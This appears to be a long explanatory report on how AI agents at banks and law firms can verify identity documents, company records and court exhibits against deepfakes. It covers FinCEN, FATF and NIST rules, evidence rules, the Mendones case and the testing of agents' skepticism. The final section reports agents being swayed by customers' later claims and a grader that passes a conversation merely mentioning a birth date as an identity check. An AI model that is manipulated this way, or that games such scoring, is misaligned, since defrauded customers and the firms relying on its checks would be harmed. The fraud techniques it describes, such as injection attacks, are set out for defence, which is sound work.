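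| Establish who owns a company | Who owns and controls it? | No, because an incorporation certificate shows that a company exists, not who owns it now |
| Screen against sanctions lists | May the bank deal with these people? | No, because the search is only as good as the name on the image |

Screening depends on the earlier steps. If a sanctioned person applies under a stolen name, the search will correctly find that the victim isn't on any list.

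The international standard, as summarized in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), also requires banks to understand what the customer wants the account for. Uploaded documents are weak evidence of that purpose too. *FATF Publications*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, warns that criminals can use AI to make paperwork for business activity that never took place.

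### What FinCEN and FATF have reported

FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about AI-made identity documents in November 2024. According to FinCEN (2024), reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images of driver's licenses and passports, used them to open accounts, and laundered the proceeds of other frauds. The alert doesn't give the number of accounts involved and is based largely on banks' suspicions.

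Banks often found fake documents only when they rechecked what a customer had submitted to open an account. Sometimes they rechecked because of how the account was used, such as money leaving as soon as it arrived. A reverse image search may then show that the face on the document comes from an online gallery of AI-made faces. An agent can run that search when the account is opened, but a newly generated face won't be in any gallery.

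The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, agreed a review titled *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). The review describes "hybrid" identities, which combine a victim's stolen details with a suspect's. In one jurisdiction, criminals used them to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

A forged license that combines a real person's name and number with the applicant's own photo can pass two good checks. The licensing authority confirms the name and number because they are real, and the applicant's selfie matches the license because both show the applicant. To catch the forgery, the bank needs something from the issuer that the applicant couldn't change, such as the photo stored on a passport's chip.

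### What US law requires

Under the US customer identification rule, 31 CFR 1020.220, a bank must generally obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. It must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* gives the standard as "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

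A bank can verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods or both. Acceptable documents include an unexpired government ID with a photo or, for a company, certified articles of incorporation. The other methods include comparing the customer's details with records from a credit bureau or public database, and checking references with another bank. A bank that uses these other methods needs procedures for customers who never appear in person.

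The rule doesn't forbid a bank from relying on an uploaded passport photo, but an image alone seems unlikely to support a reasonable belief now that convincing fakes cost about $15.

A mobile driver's license is a better option. On September 8, 2026, FinCEN and four banking agencies confirmed that it can count as a government-issued document, including when someone applies online. Banks don't have to accept one and must still consider any signs of fraud (NCUA 2026, the credit union regulator's copy of the guidance). A bank that does accept one needs software to read the license's signed data, since a screenshot isn't enough.

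The kind of record described earlier would help a bank meet the rule's record-keeping requirements. The bank must keep a description of each document it relied on, the methods it used and their results, and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. If an agent found two different birth dates and picked one without reporting the conflict, the bank would have no record of how it was resolved.

A separate regulation, the Customer Due Diligence Rule, requires banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company opening an account, plus one person who controls the company. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can generally take the company's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt it.

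This part of the law is changing:

- In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the owner checks every time an existing company customer opens another account, as Flashner, in *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*, explains.
- On November 17, FinCEN proposed making that relief permanent. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).
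- The government has dropped most of the ownership reports that companies were supposed to file with FinCEN, as reported by Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a final rule on this reporting that took effect on August 14.

For most US companies, an agent therefore has no federal ownership register to query.

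### What NIST adds

NIST, the US standards agency, gives much more detail about how to check someone's identity remotely in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4; the relevant volume is Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). NIST wrote them for federal online services, so they don't bind banks, but they are a useful specification for an agent.

NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* requires an identity service to check every core detail, such as name and date of birth, against an authoritative or credible source. A credible source, such as a regulated credit bureau, holds data that it can trace to an authoritative source or has compared across several sources.

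The service must then confirm that the identity belongs to the applicant. It can compare the applicant's face with the photo on the document, send a code to a confirmed address or phone number, have the applicant log in to an existing account, or make a tiny deposit and ask for the amount. NIST bans personal-knowledge questions for this purpose and doesn't count knowing a Social Security number as evidence.

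For physical documents, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* calls for live capture, in which the applicant photographs the document during the session instead of uploading a file. Software must also compare any barcode or machine-readable text with the printed details. It may accept no more than 10% of false documents and reject no more than 10% of genuine ones.

Software that meets these limits still needs other checks. If 100 of 10,000 applicants present forgeries, the software could accept 10 of the forgeries and reject 990 honest applicants, who would make up about 92% of the people it rejected.

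Live capture mainly helps against someone who holds a fake in front of the camera. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed a prepared image or video into the system, which Das and colleagues call an *injection attack*. Comparing faces doesn't prevent this, because the fake video can show a matching face. NIST requires services to look for virtual cameras and altered media, and to include random requests in video calls, such as moving an object in front of the face. It warns that live capture and similar defenses can't stop every injection attack.

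Some applicants may try to avoid the live check by reporting repeated technical problems or asking to switch to another channel, according to FinCEN. The agent should then offer a branch visit or another check of similar strength, which also works for honest people with a broken camera. If it tried to be helpful by accepting an ordinary upload instead, a fraudster could avoid the live check.

Identity checks also limit what the agent can tell the customer. An insurer should explain which fact failed a check, but NIST requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. If the agent replied "the date of birth is wrong", a thief could keep guessing. The agent can instead say that it couldn't confirm the customer's identity and explain how to reach a person. US banks must also keep suspicious activity reports confidential, so the agent should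 never mention one.

### Where the EU rules stand

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation applies from July 10, 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws based on earlier EU directives. The regulation will let them verify a person in either of two ways:

- an identity document or passport, with information from independent sources where relevant
- an electronic ID that meets the EU's "substantial" or "high" security level, together with relevant approved trust services

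The EU digital identity wallet, a phone app for government-backed identity data and other credentials, is designed for the electronic route. EU law gives each member state until late December 2026 to offer one, and most banks until about the end of 2027 to accept it. In early December 2026, a bank can't assume that a customer has a wallet, so it still needs another way to check the customer's identity.

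Companies have a similar tool in the *qualified electronic seal*, a digital signature from a legal entity. Vaziry and colleagues explain that the certificate behind the seal contains an identifier for the company. Unlike an uploaded incorporation certificate, a seal on an account application shows that someone with access to the company's signing key approved the application.

### What each check confirms

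| Check | What it confirms | Who can't use it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a passport's chip | The country signed these details and this photo | People without a chipped passport or a phone that can read it | Whether the holder is present, or has reported the passport stolen |
| Matching a US driver's license | The details agree with the state's record | People without a license, or from states that don't take part | Whose face is on the uploaded card |
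| Matching a Social Security number | The name, birth date and number belong together | People without a number, or who don't consent | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Company register | The company exists, and often who its directors are | Sole traders and many partnerships | Whether the filings are true, and often who owns it |
| Bank-data link | The applicant can log in to an account in this name | People without an online bank account | Whether the login is stolen, or the other bank was fooled |
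| EU wallet | A member state identified the wallet's owner | People without a wallet, including most non-EU residents | Whether the owner is acting for someone else |

Only the passport chip and the wallet give the bank identity data signed by or for a government. The license and Social Security services check details that the applicant typed in, so someone with a complete set of stolen details can pass both. Adding more checks of this kind does little to stop that person.

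Chip reading also needs a live face comparison. NIST allows face matching at most one wrong match in 10,000 comparisons and one wrong rejection in 100. Das and colleagues note that chips are also vulnerable to relay attacks, in which the system communicates with a genuine chip somewhere else.

Using data from a customer's account at another bank to verify identity can repeat that bank's mistake. If a criminal opens an account at one bank with a forged license, a second bank may accept that account as evidence of identity. The second bank should give more weight to an account that has been in normal use for years.

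None of these checks will catch a *money mule*, someone who opens an account in their own name and lets a criminal use it. Everything the mule says about their identity is true. The bank can catch this only by asking what the account is for and watching how the customer uses it.

### A company account, worked through

Suppose a small catering company in Florida applies online to open an account at a US bank. Its director, Dana Reyes, uploads the incorporation certificate and a photo of a US passport. Reyes claims to own 60% of the company and says Chris Lund owns the other 40%.

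The agent looks up the company in the state register and finds an active company with the same name and number, formed in 2021. This confirms that the company exists, but doesn't connect Reyes to it, because anyone can get copies of public filings.

Reyes then uses the bank's app to read the passport chip and record a live video. Software confirms the issuing country's digital signature on the chip and matches Reyes's face to the photo stored there. With Reyes's consent, the Social Security Administration confirms that the name, birth date and Social Security number match.

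The register lists Reyes as the only director, but that change was filed nine days ago. Reyes may have just bought the business, or may have hijacked it by filing a false change. A hijacker could have uploaded the same two genuine documents, so the agent passes the question to a member of staff, who writes to the former director at the address in last year's filing. The former director confirms the sale.

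Lund has no passport and photographs a driver's license in the app. The state's record matches the license, including the address, but the Social Security check finds no match. A trained employee calls Lund, who recently married and has updated the Social Security record but not the license. The county confirms the marriage, and the Social Security check succeeds under the new surname.

The bank still needs to confirm that the applicant is Lund, because the license could be a hybrid. It mails a code to the address on the state's record, and Lund enters the code in the app. Someone who had only stolen Lund's details would not have received the letter.

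| Fact | What the customer sent | What settled it | Verification status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company exists | Incorporation certificate | State register | Confirmed |
| The applicant is Reyes | Passport photo | Chip, live face comparison and Social Security match | Confirmed |
| Reyes can act for the company | Nothing useful | Register and the former director | Confirmed |
| The co-owner is Lund | License photo | License and Social Security matches, marriage record and mailed code | Confirmed |
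| Reyes and Lund are the only owners | Their statement | Nothing | Unverified |

Finally, software screens the company, Reyes and Lund against the sanctions lists, using both of Lund's surnames, and finds no matches. The bank can open the account because the law lets it rely on the company's statement about its owners.

But the last row should stay "unverified". If a sanctioned person secretly owns the company, the bank has screened the wrong people. An agent that later sees most of the company's income going to a stranger should be able to tell that nobody confirmed the owners.

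### People with thin records

Strict checks can shut out people who have done nothing wrong. NIST lists groups who may need help, including homeless people, disabled people, older people, disaster victims, and people with no bank account or little credit history. A credit bureau may also have no record of a recent immigrant.

The White House's May 2026 executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* told US regulators to consider stronger identification rules that account for the risks of foreign consular ID cards. Consulates issue these cards to their citizens abroad, and some immigrants have few other photo IDs. If banks stop accepting the cards, they may block some fraud, but they will also exclude some honest customers.

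The current US rule lets banks open accounts for some people who lack standard ID. Banks that use non-documentary methods must have procedures for people who can't present an unexpired photo ID, and they can set terms for using an account while they finish checking. For example, a bank might open an account with a low balance limit.

NIST recommends *trusted referees*, who are staff trained to handle unusual cases, and lets other people vouch for an applicant. Fraudsters will look for the easiest route, so NIST requires these alternatives to provide comparable assurance overall. For facial recognition, no demographic group's error rates may be more than 25% above the overall rate. Banks should also count how many people abandon applications at each step, since many honest people will give up without complaining.

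### Privacy and dependence on a few data holders

Identity checks collect data that would be valuable to thieves. Mondaq's *Agencies Permit Banks and Credit Unions to Obtain Customer TINs* explains that US regulators now let banks get taxpayer numbers from third parties, because customers worried about data breaches had become reluctant to provide them. The bank still obtains the number this way, even though the customer doesn't have to enter it.

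A bank often doesn't need to store copies of identity documents. The US identification rule requires only a description of the documents the bank relied on. However, FinCEN found that banks often catch fakes by re-examining the original documents, which is a good reason to keep the images for a while. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the images and delete them after a fixed period, unless an investigation or another law requires the bank to keep them. Under NIST's guidelines, the bank also needs explicit consent to use face data and a public policy for deleting it.

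Collecting extra information can create other risks. FinCEN's November proposal would confirm that banks can ask about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale warns that Congress, states or a future administration may examine why a bank collected this information and whether anyone used it for immigration enforcement, so an agent shouldn't ask about either subject on its own initiative.

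Checking with the source also makes banks depend on a few organizations. If the Social Security Administration has the wrong birth date for someone, that person may fail the same check at every bank. A credit bureau may have copied the error, so a matching record there isn't independent confirmation. NIST recommends supporting several data sources. The agent should also let customers correct a record and try again. If a matching service goes down, the agent should offer a branch visit to anyone who can't wait.

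## Handling exhibits and records in legal work

Lawyers often have to take a position on a document before anyone has confirmed it, whereas a bank can finish its checks before opening an account. Lawyers also face an opponent who gains by attacking the document. They can't freely call people who might know whether it is genuine, because a call may reveal a client's secrets or break the rules on contacting the other side.

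### Three jobs for an agent

An agent may organize a client's documents, assess the other side's exhibits, or check the law that a brief cites.

| Job | What to confirm | Where to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organize the client's documents | Whether a court order exists and is still in force | The docket, a court's official list of filings and orders |
| | Who owns a property or runs a company | The land or company register |
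| | Who wrote a message, and what came before and after it | The original phone or account |
| Assess the other side's exhibits | The same points, and whether anything is missing | The same registers, plus originals that the lawyer demands from the opponent or a third party |
| Check cited law | Whether the judgment exists, contains the quoted words and still stands | The court's official text, then later decisions |

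When an agent turns a client's files into a timeline, it should write "the client's screenshot shows Cole agreeing on March 14" rather than "Cole agreed on March 14", so that the lawyer knows what evidence the entry is based on.

The agent can search public dockets and registers freely. It should get the lawyer's approval before calling the client's bank, since the call may disclose that the client is in a dispute. It should also get approval before sending a client's files to an outside forgery detector.

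A lawyer normally checks the other side's exhibits through *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, or by subpoenaing someone outside the case. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.2 generally bars a lawyer from discussing a case with someone whom another lawyer represents in it, unless the other lawyer consents. An agent that emailed the opponent to verify an invoice could put its firm in breach of this rule.

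Courts have so far focused much more on cited law than on evidence. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, a law firm's tracker, lists 943 entries on AI in drafting and filings and 16 on privilege or evidence. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* attributes more than 200 instances of false AI-generated citations and quotations to legal professionals. Checking cited law is the easiest of the three jobs to do well, because courts publish their judgments and ordinary code can compare a quotation with the official text. Showing that a judgment still stands is harder, because a database may have missed a later reversal. AI judges given incomplete records made this kind of mistake with internet standards.

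### What Rules 901 and 902 require

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to show that it is what they say it is. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item genuine, and a witness who says "that's the text he sent me" is usually enough. A judge who thinks a letter is probably fake must still treat it as meeting this rule if a reasonable jury could disagree.

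An agent therefore shouldn't change a document's verification status to "confirmed" just because a court admitted it. The jury may still decide that the document is forged, or that it is genuine but its contents are false.

Rule 902 lets some records in without a witness to vouch for them. These are the most useful routes for an agent to know:

| Rule | Kind of record | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
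| 902(1) | Sealed and signed public document | The public body |
| 902(4) | Certified copy of a public record, such as a deed | The office that keeps it |
| 902(11) | Business record, such as a bank statement | The record's custodian or another qualified person |
| 902(13) | Output of an electronic system, such as a server log | A qualified person who certifies that the system produces accurate results |
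| 902(14) | Data copied from a phone or other device | A qualified person who certifies that the copy matches, usually by comparing hashes |

In most of these rows, the person who vouches for the record is the one who keeps it. If a client hands over a PDF of a bank statement, someone may have to testify about it and answer questions about where it has been. If the lawyer gets the same statement from the bank with a certificate, it can be admitted without live testimony. Something like a source query therefore already makes a record easier to admit under the evidence rules, and ordering the certified copy early addresses both forgery and admissibility.

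As with any source query, the certificate has to come directly from the record's keeper, and it has to meet the terms of the rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, reports that the government tried and failed to prove someone's tribal status with a Rule 902(11) certificate in some recent federal prosecutions. Even with a proper certificate, the other side can still object that the information is unreliable, according to the official note to Rule 902(13).

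### How fabricated videos ended a case

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in California's Alameda County Superior Court. In March 2025 the plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked for summary judgment, a ruling in their favor without a trial, and attached videos and images as proof. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had made or altered nine of the exhibits. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists all nine.

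Two of them, 6A and 6C, appeared to show a woman named Geri Haas giving a statement. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes the judge's description of people who spoke in a monotone, didn't pause where one would expect and seemed robotic. The mouth in one video didn't match the words. But the judge had more than these flaws to go on:

- Another exhibit, number 36, seemed to show the real Haas, so the judge could compare them. In the suspect videos, the face lacked expression and the footage looped, as a report on the EDRM legal technology site describes.
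- At a hearing on June 12, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses in the exhibits had died or that she couldn't reach them.
- The plaintiffs tried to shift the blame for the video to Haas. Its metadata named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's reply that Apple's AI features didn't arrive until iOS 18 and needed at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

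The metadata carried weight here because it contradicted the plaintiffs' own explanation.

In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits under threat of dismissal. On September 9, 2025, she ended the case for good. PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference* explains that she considered a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. She refused to reconsider in early November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. (TechSpot says lawyers submitted the video, which is wrong.)

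The visible flaws made this an easy case, and better videos might not have aroused suspicion. The other clues would work just as well against a flawless video. An agent can compare a recording with a known genuine one, check whether the metadata conflicts with the story, and ask whether anyone can reach the witness. The last check is the most useful because a living witness can say whether they made the recording.

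### What lawyers must check

Lawyers have long had a duty not to offer evidence they know is false. Under Model Rule 3.3, which states have adopted in various forms, a lawyer who later learns that evidence they offered was false must try to correct it, if necessary by telling the court. The National Center for State Courts knows of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence. But a lawyer who never checks a client's files may not know that one is fake, so a ban on knowing use does little to keep a client's convincing forgery out of court.

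Louisiana went further in 2025 with Act 250, which took effect on August 1 of that year. The Louisiana State Law Institute's *LSLI Disposition Sheet for the Code of Civil Procedure* (2025) reproduces the text. It puts three duties on people in civil cases:

- Lawyers must use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. If they knew or should have known that it was false or artificially manipulated, and don't say so, they face contempt of court and professional discipline.
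- A party who reasonably suspects that the other side's exhibits are fake must raise this at a pretrial conference or hearing.
- A party who has reason to know that their own exhibits are fake must disclose it.

The last two duties don't apply to demonstrative exhibits, such as a diagram that helps a witness explain an accident. The duty to verify applies only to lawyers, so it wouldn't have applied to the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, though the duty to disclose might have.

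The act doesn't define reasonable diligence. A record of what an agent checked, with whom and when, should help a lawyer show it, but the record can also count against the lawyer. If the agent reports that an invoice carries a phone number the company didn't yet have, and the lawyer files the invoice anyway, the report is good evidence that the lawyer should have known. Requiring the lawyer to answer every flag in writing before filing would be safer than having the agent flag less, as some firms may be tempted to do. The answer can be as short as "the company moved its number over from its old office".

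### Two federal drafts

The federal committee has been working on two rules about AI, and neither was in force in early December 2026.

Proposed Rule 707 is about the reliability of AI evidence. Thomson Reuters distinguishes *acknowledged* AI evidence, such as an accident reconstruction that everyone knows a computer made, from *unacknowledged* evidence, such as a fabricated receipt that someone passes off as real. Rule 707 covers only the acknowledged kind, so it doesn't address forgery. It would apply, for example, when a technician runs a face through recognition software and reports the match in court without knowing how the software works. A human expert who identified the face would have to show that their methods were reliable, and the software would have to meet the same standard under Rule 707.

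The rule would still affect how lawyers challenge suspected forgeries. A detector's finding that a signature is 97% likely to be fake is the kind of opinion an expert would give. Under the revised draft, a lawyer who wanted to show a jury that score would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. This requirement seems right, given how often detectors flag genuine documents.

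The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, and most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but chose not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

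Draft Rule 901(c) is the one about deepfakes. It has two steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, at least in part. Saying "that's a deepfake" isn't enough.
2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouches for it won't ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness.

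The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. An item that passed both steps could still be challenged in front of the jury.

The committee decided in May that it didn't need this rule for now, but kept refining the text so that it could act quickly later. It discussed deepfakes with outside experts on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the meeting she doesn't believe there will be a scientific method for detecting AI images. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

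### Whether the burden should shift

People who want to keep the existing rules point out that courts have seen few deepfakes. Of the 931 federal judges who replied to a Federal Judicial Center survey in January 2026, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake, most of them just once. *Mendones* also shows that a judge can already end a case over fabricated evidence. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) adds that the technology may change too fast for new rules to be useful. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the October meeting to consider whether either draft was necessary.

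The survey is good evidence that challenges are rare in federal court, but much weaker evidence that fakes are rare, because nobody challenges a fake that they believe. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which prosecutors obtained an indictment with fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. They later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. Nobody has established that AI made the material. As Brinsa describes it, the survey covered photos and recordings, so it is weak evidence about forged invoices or bank statements. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes. A Virginia state judge has called those disputes a hotbed for fabricated images.

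The argument for shifting the burden is that Rule 901 relies on witnesses, and a witness can't reliably identify their brother's voice when a clone sounds exactly like it. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, proposed a different second step from the committee's. Once the challenger had shown that a jury could reasonably find AI fabrication, the judge would admit the item only if its value as evidence outweighed the harm to the challenger. This test gives judges more freedom than 901(c) but makes their rulings harder to predict.

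The committee's version applies only to generative AI, so a bank statement that someone altered by hand in an image editor would still face only the low bar. The court has no reason to care which tool the forger used, and the challenger often can't tell. The committee is asking, though, whether the draft should cover more than generative AI.

A larger worry is what would count as a reason for doubt. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested a list that includes missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the lack of an original file. All of these are normal for an honest person who has only a screenshot. Suppose a tenant saved a landlord's threats as screenshots and then lost the phone. If a judge treated the missing original as enough for the first step, the tenant would need to meet the higher standard without the original, which is the only thing that could meet it.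 A company with complete server logs would not have this problem. Brinsa similarly concludes that courts will increasingly favor whoever holds a file's history.

On balance, a higher burden after a specific, supported challenge seems reasonable, as long as missing data alone doesn't trigger it. Little evidence supports adopting such a rule now.

### When genuine evidence is called fake

When forgery is easy, real evidence is also easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the *liar's dividend* in 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception*. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, warned in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) that lawyers could claim genuine police body-camera footage was altered, and that the claim might succeed where people distrust the police.

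Courts have mostly rejected such claims when nothing supported them:

- In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court agreed that the defense couldn't show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.
- In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal court overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer baselessly called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured".
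- In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated body-camera footage. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that new Canadian guidance asks judges to decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them because the technology exists nor brushing them aside.

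These rulings are reassuring about lawyers who say it aloud. They can't stop a juror from privately thinking that any video might be fake.

An agent should treat a claim that a document is forged as unverified, whether it comes from the other side or its own. It should ask what specific fact supports the claim and then check that fact. For example, if someone says that a contract dated 2021 names a company formed in 2023, the agent can check the formation date in the company register.

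An honest client's best protection is to keep the original. The agent should ask for the phone, the untouched file and any backup as soon as a document looks important, because people replace phones and apps delete old messages. A digital signature or Content Credentials can also help if the file has them.

### A client's screenshot, worked through

Suppose a house painter is suing a customer, Morgan Cole, for $6,000 of extra work. The painter uploads a screenshot of a text exchange from March 14, in which a message under Cole's name reads, "Yes, go ahead with the extra rooms, $6,000 is fine." Cole's lawyer says Cole never agreed to that.

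The agent records as unverified both that Cole sent this message and that Cole agreed to pay $6,000. It also notes that the image doesn't show the sender's number, or anything before or after the message. The name at the top comes from the painter's own contact list, so it would read "Morgan Cole" whatever number the message came from.

The painter's testimony would probably be enough to get the screenshot admitted under Rule 901. The agent should still recommend getting more evidence of authenticity, because Cole disputes the message and the whole case depends on it.

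1. The lawyer tells the painter to keep the phone, delete nothing and turn off automatic deletion.
2. A technician copies the whole conversation from the phone, calculates a hash and certifies the copy under Rule 902(14). The number matches the one on the contract that Cole signed. This shows what is on the painter's phone, but the painter has had that phone all along.
3. The painter's phone company provides its log, which lists a text from Cole's number at 6:42 p.m. on March 14. Such logs generally give times and numbers but not the words. If the two had used WhatsApp or iMessage, the log wouldn't list the message at all, and its absence would mean nothing.
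4. The lawyer requests Cole's copy of the conversation in discovery. US law generally bars messaging companies from giving the contents to the other side in a civil case, so it has to come from Cole.

Cole's copy contains the same message, which is strong confirmation because Cole had every reason to leave it out. A missing message wouldn't have proved forgery, since Cole could have deleted it. The lawyer might then have needed an expert to examine both phones and their backups.

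But both copies also contain a text Cole sent 11 minutes later: "Actually leave the upstairs for now, just do the hall and kitchen." The painter's estimate priced the hall and kitchen at $2,500 and the upstairs at $3,500. When the lawyer asks about this, the painter says Cole called the next day and approved the upstairs after all.

| Statement | Evidence | Verification status |
| --- | --- | --- |
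| Cole sent the message in the screenshot | Both phones and the phone company's log | Confirmed |
| Cole then withdrew approval for the upstairs | Both phones | Confirmed |
| Cole approved the upstairs again by phone | The painter's word | Unverified |

The screenshot was genuine, and a forgery detector would have correctly passed it, but filing it alone would have misled the court about $3,500 of the claim. The lawyer should file the whole conversation instead. The agent can also look for the call in the phone company's log. A nine-minute call from Cole on March 15 would fit the painter's account, though only Cole and the painter know what they said.

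## Testing whether an agent is skeptical enough

The procedures for insurers, banks and lawyers work only if the agent follows them, and ordinary performance tests don't show whether it does. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, 2026) gave agents tasks such as shopping online among scams. A model's performance on the task was a surprisingly poor predictor of how well it told good advice from bad. A firm therefore needs to test skepticism separately.

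### What the test must contain

| Part of the test | Failure it exposes |
| --- | --- |
| Matched genuine and forged files | Approving or refusing nearly everything, or reacting to irrelevant details |
| A source the agent can query at a cost | Never asking, or asking about everything |
| Some sources that are silent or wrong | Treating silence as an answer, or a mistaken record as final |
| Claims that arrive in later messages | Dropping a correct decision because the customer added a story |
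| Scoring by recorded outcome | Saying the right thing and doing the wrong one |

Each forged file should be paired with a genuine one that differs only in the fact that matters. If all the forged receipts are blurry or for large sums, an agent can score well by distrusting blurry files and large sums. Labels can also reveal the answer. When Pai and Xian (2026) built *FraudBench*, a test of banking agents, they had a language model remove hints such as account names that contained the word "mule". The agent shouldn't know that the test contains forgeries, just as Ren and colleagues didn't tell their loan reviewers.

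A few test cases should use documents whose authenticity doesn't match the truth of the claim. An honest customer might send a re-created receipt for a real purchase, and a dishonest one might send a genuine invoice from a shell company. An agent that checks only whether the file is authentic will get both cases wrong.

The test should penalize or limit queries, because an agent that can query everything without restriction doesn't have to use judgment. Khosravi and Huo capped the number of tool calls in SUFFICE and withheld some of the evidence. When a source returns no answer or a wrong one, the test should count how often the agent looks for other evidence or passes the case to staff. Otherwise an agent could avoid every mistake by passing every case to staff.

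The customer should also make some claims after the first decision, since Yao and colleagues found that most of the models they tested accepted such claims more readily. But some of the later information should be true and come from a reliable source, because an agent that ignored everything new would resist manipulation but miss real corrections. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, the agent matches six invoices against purchase orders and delivery records, and a correction to a delivery record creates a discrepancy in an invoice that had matched.

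The score should be based on what the agent did. *Veritas* (2026) compares two AI-written programs that scored the same customer-service task. One counted a conversation that mentioned a date of birth as an identity check. The other checked for a new entry in the database's verification history and correctly failed a run that had none.

Outcomes don't show the agent's reasons. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures fraud by the money in orders that cleared. It notes that if an agent never orders from a fraudulent supplier, the record can't show whether the agent recognized the fraud or just stopped writing to the supplier. The test should therefore also check the verification status that the agent's system recorded for each fact.

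### Why accuracy is a poor score

Suppose a test has 100 genuine and 100 forged files. Agent A approves 98 of the genuine files and 40 of the forged ones. Agent B approves 60 of the genuine files and 5 of the forged ones. Their accuracies are close, at 79% and 77.5%.

In practice, far fewer than half of the files will be forged. If an insurer receives 10,000 files and 2% are forged, agent A approves 80 forgeries and refuses 196 honest people. Agent B approves 10 forgeries and refuses 3,920 honest people. B stops 70 more forgeries than A but refuses 3,724 more honest people, or about 53 for each extra forgery it stops.

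Accuracy on the realistic mix would be even more misleading, because an agent that approved everything would be right 98% of the time. The firm needs to measure false acceptances and false refusals separately.

Agents A and B only read the files. Agent C queries the source about every file. As in the vet example, the sources expose 95% of false claims and wrongly contradict 2% of honest customers. Agent D queries only the files its detector flags, and approves the rest. The detector matches DDA, catching 59.4% of fakes and flagging 5% of genuine files. To keep the arithmetic simple, C and D refuse every claim the source contradicts, although a real agent should ask the customer first.

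| Agent | Accuracy in the test | Forgeries approved in 10,000 files | Honest people refused | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, trusts most files | 79% | 80 | 196 | 0 |
| B, distrusts many files | 77.5% | 10 | 3,920 | 0 |
| C, queries everything | 96.5% | 10 | 196 | 10,000 |
| D, queries flagged files | 78% | 87 | 10 | 609 |

C looks much better than D if we ignore the cost of queries. At $3 each, C's extra queries cost about $28,200, and they stop 77 more false claims worth $30,800 in total. But C also refuses 186 more honest people. If each of them suffers $100 of harm, D comes out about $16,000 ahead. If a query cost 50 cents instead, C would be ahead by about $7,500. Readers can't make this comparison if a test report leaves out the number of queries.

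### Skepticism or mere reluctance

An agent can approve fewer forgeries because it is better at recognizing false claims, or because it says no more often. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate the two with a method from signal detection theory. Applied to uploaded files, it uses H, the share of genuine files that the agent approves, and F, the share of forged files that it approves:

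sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

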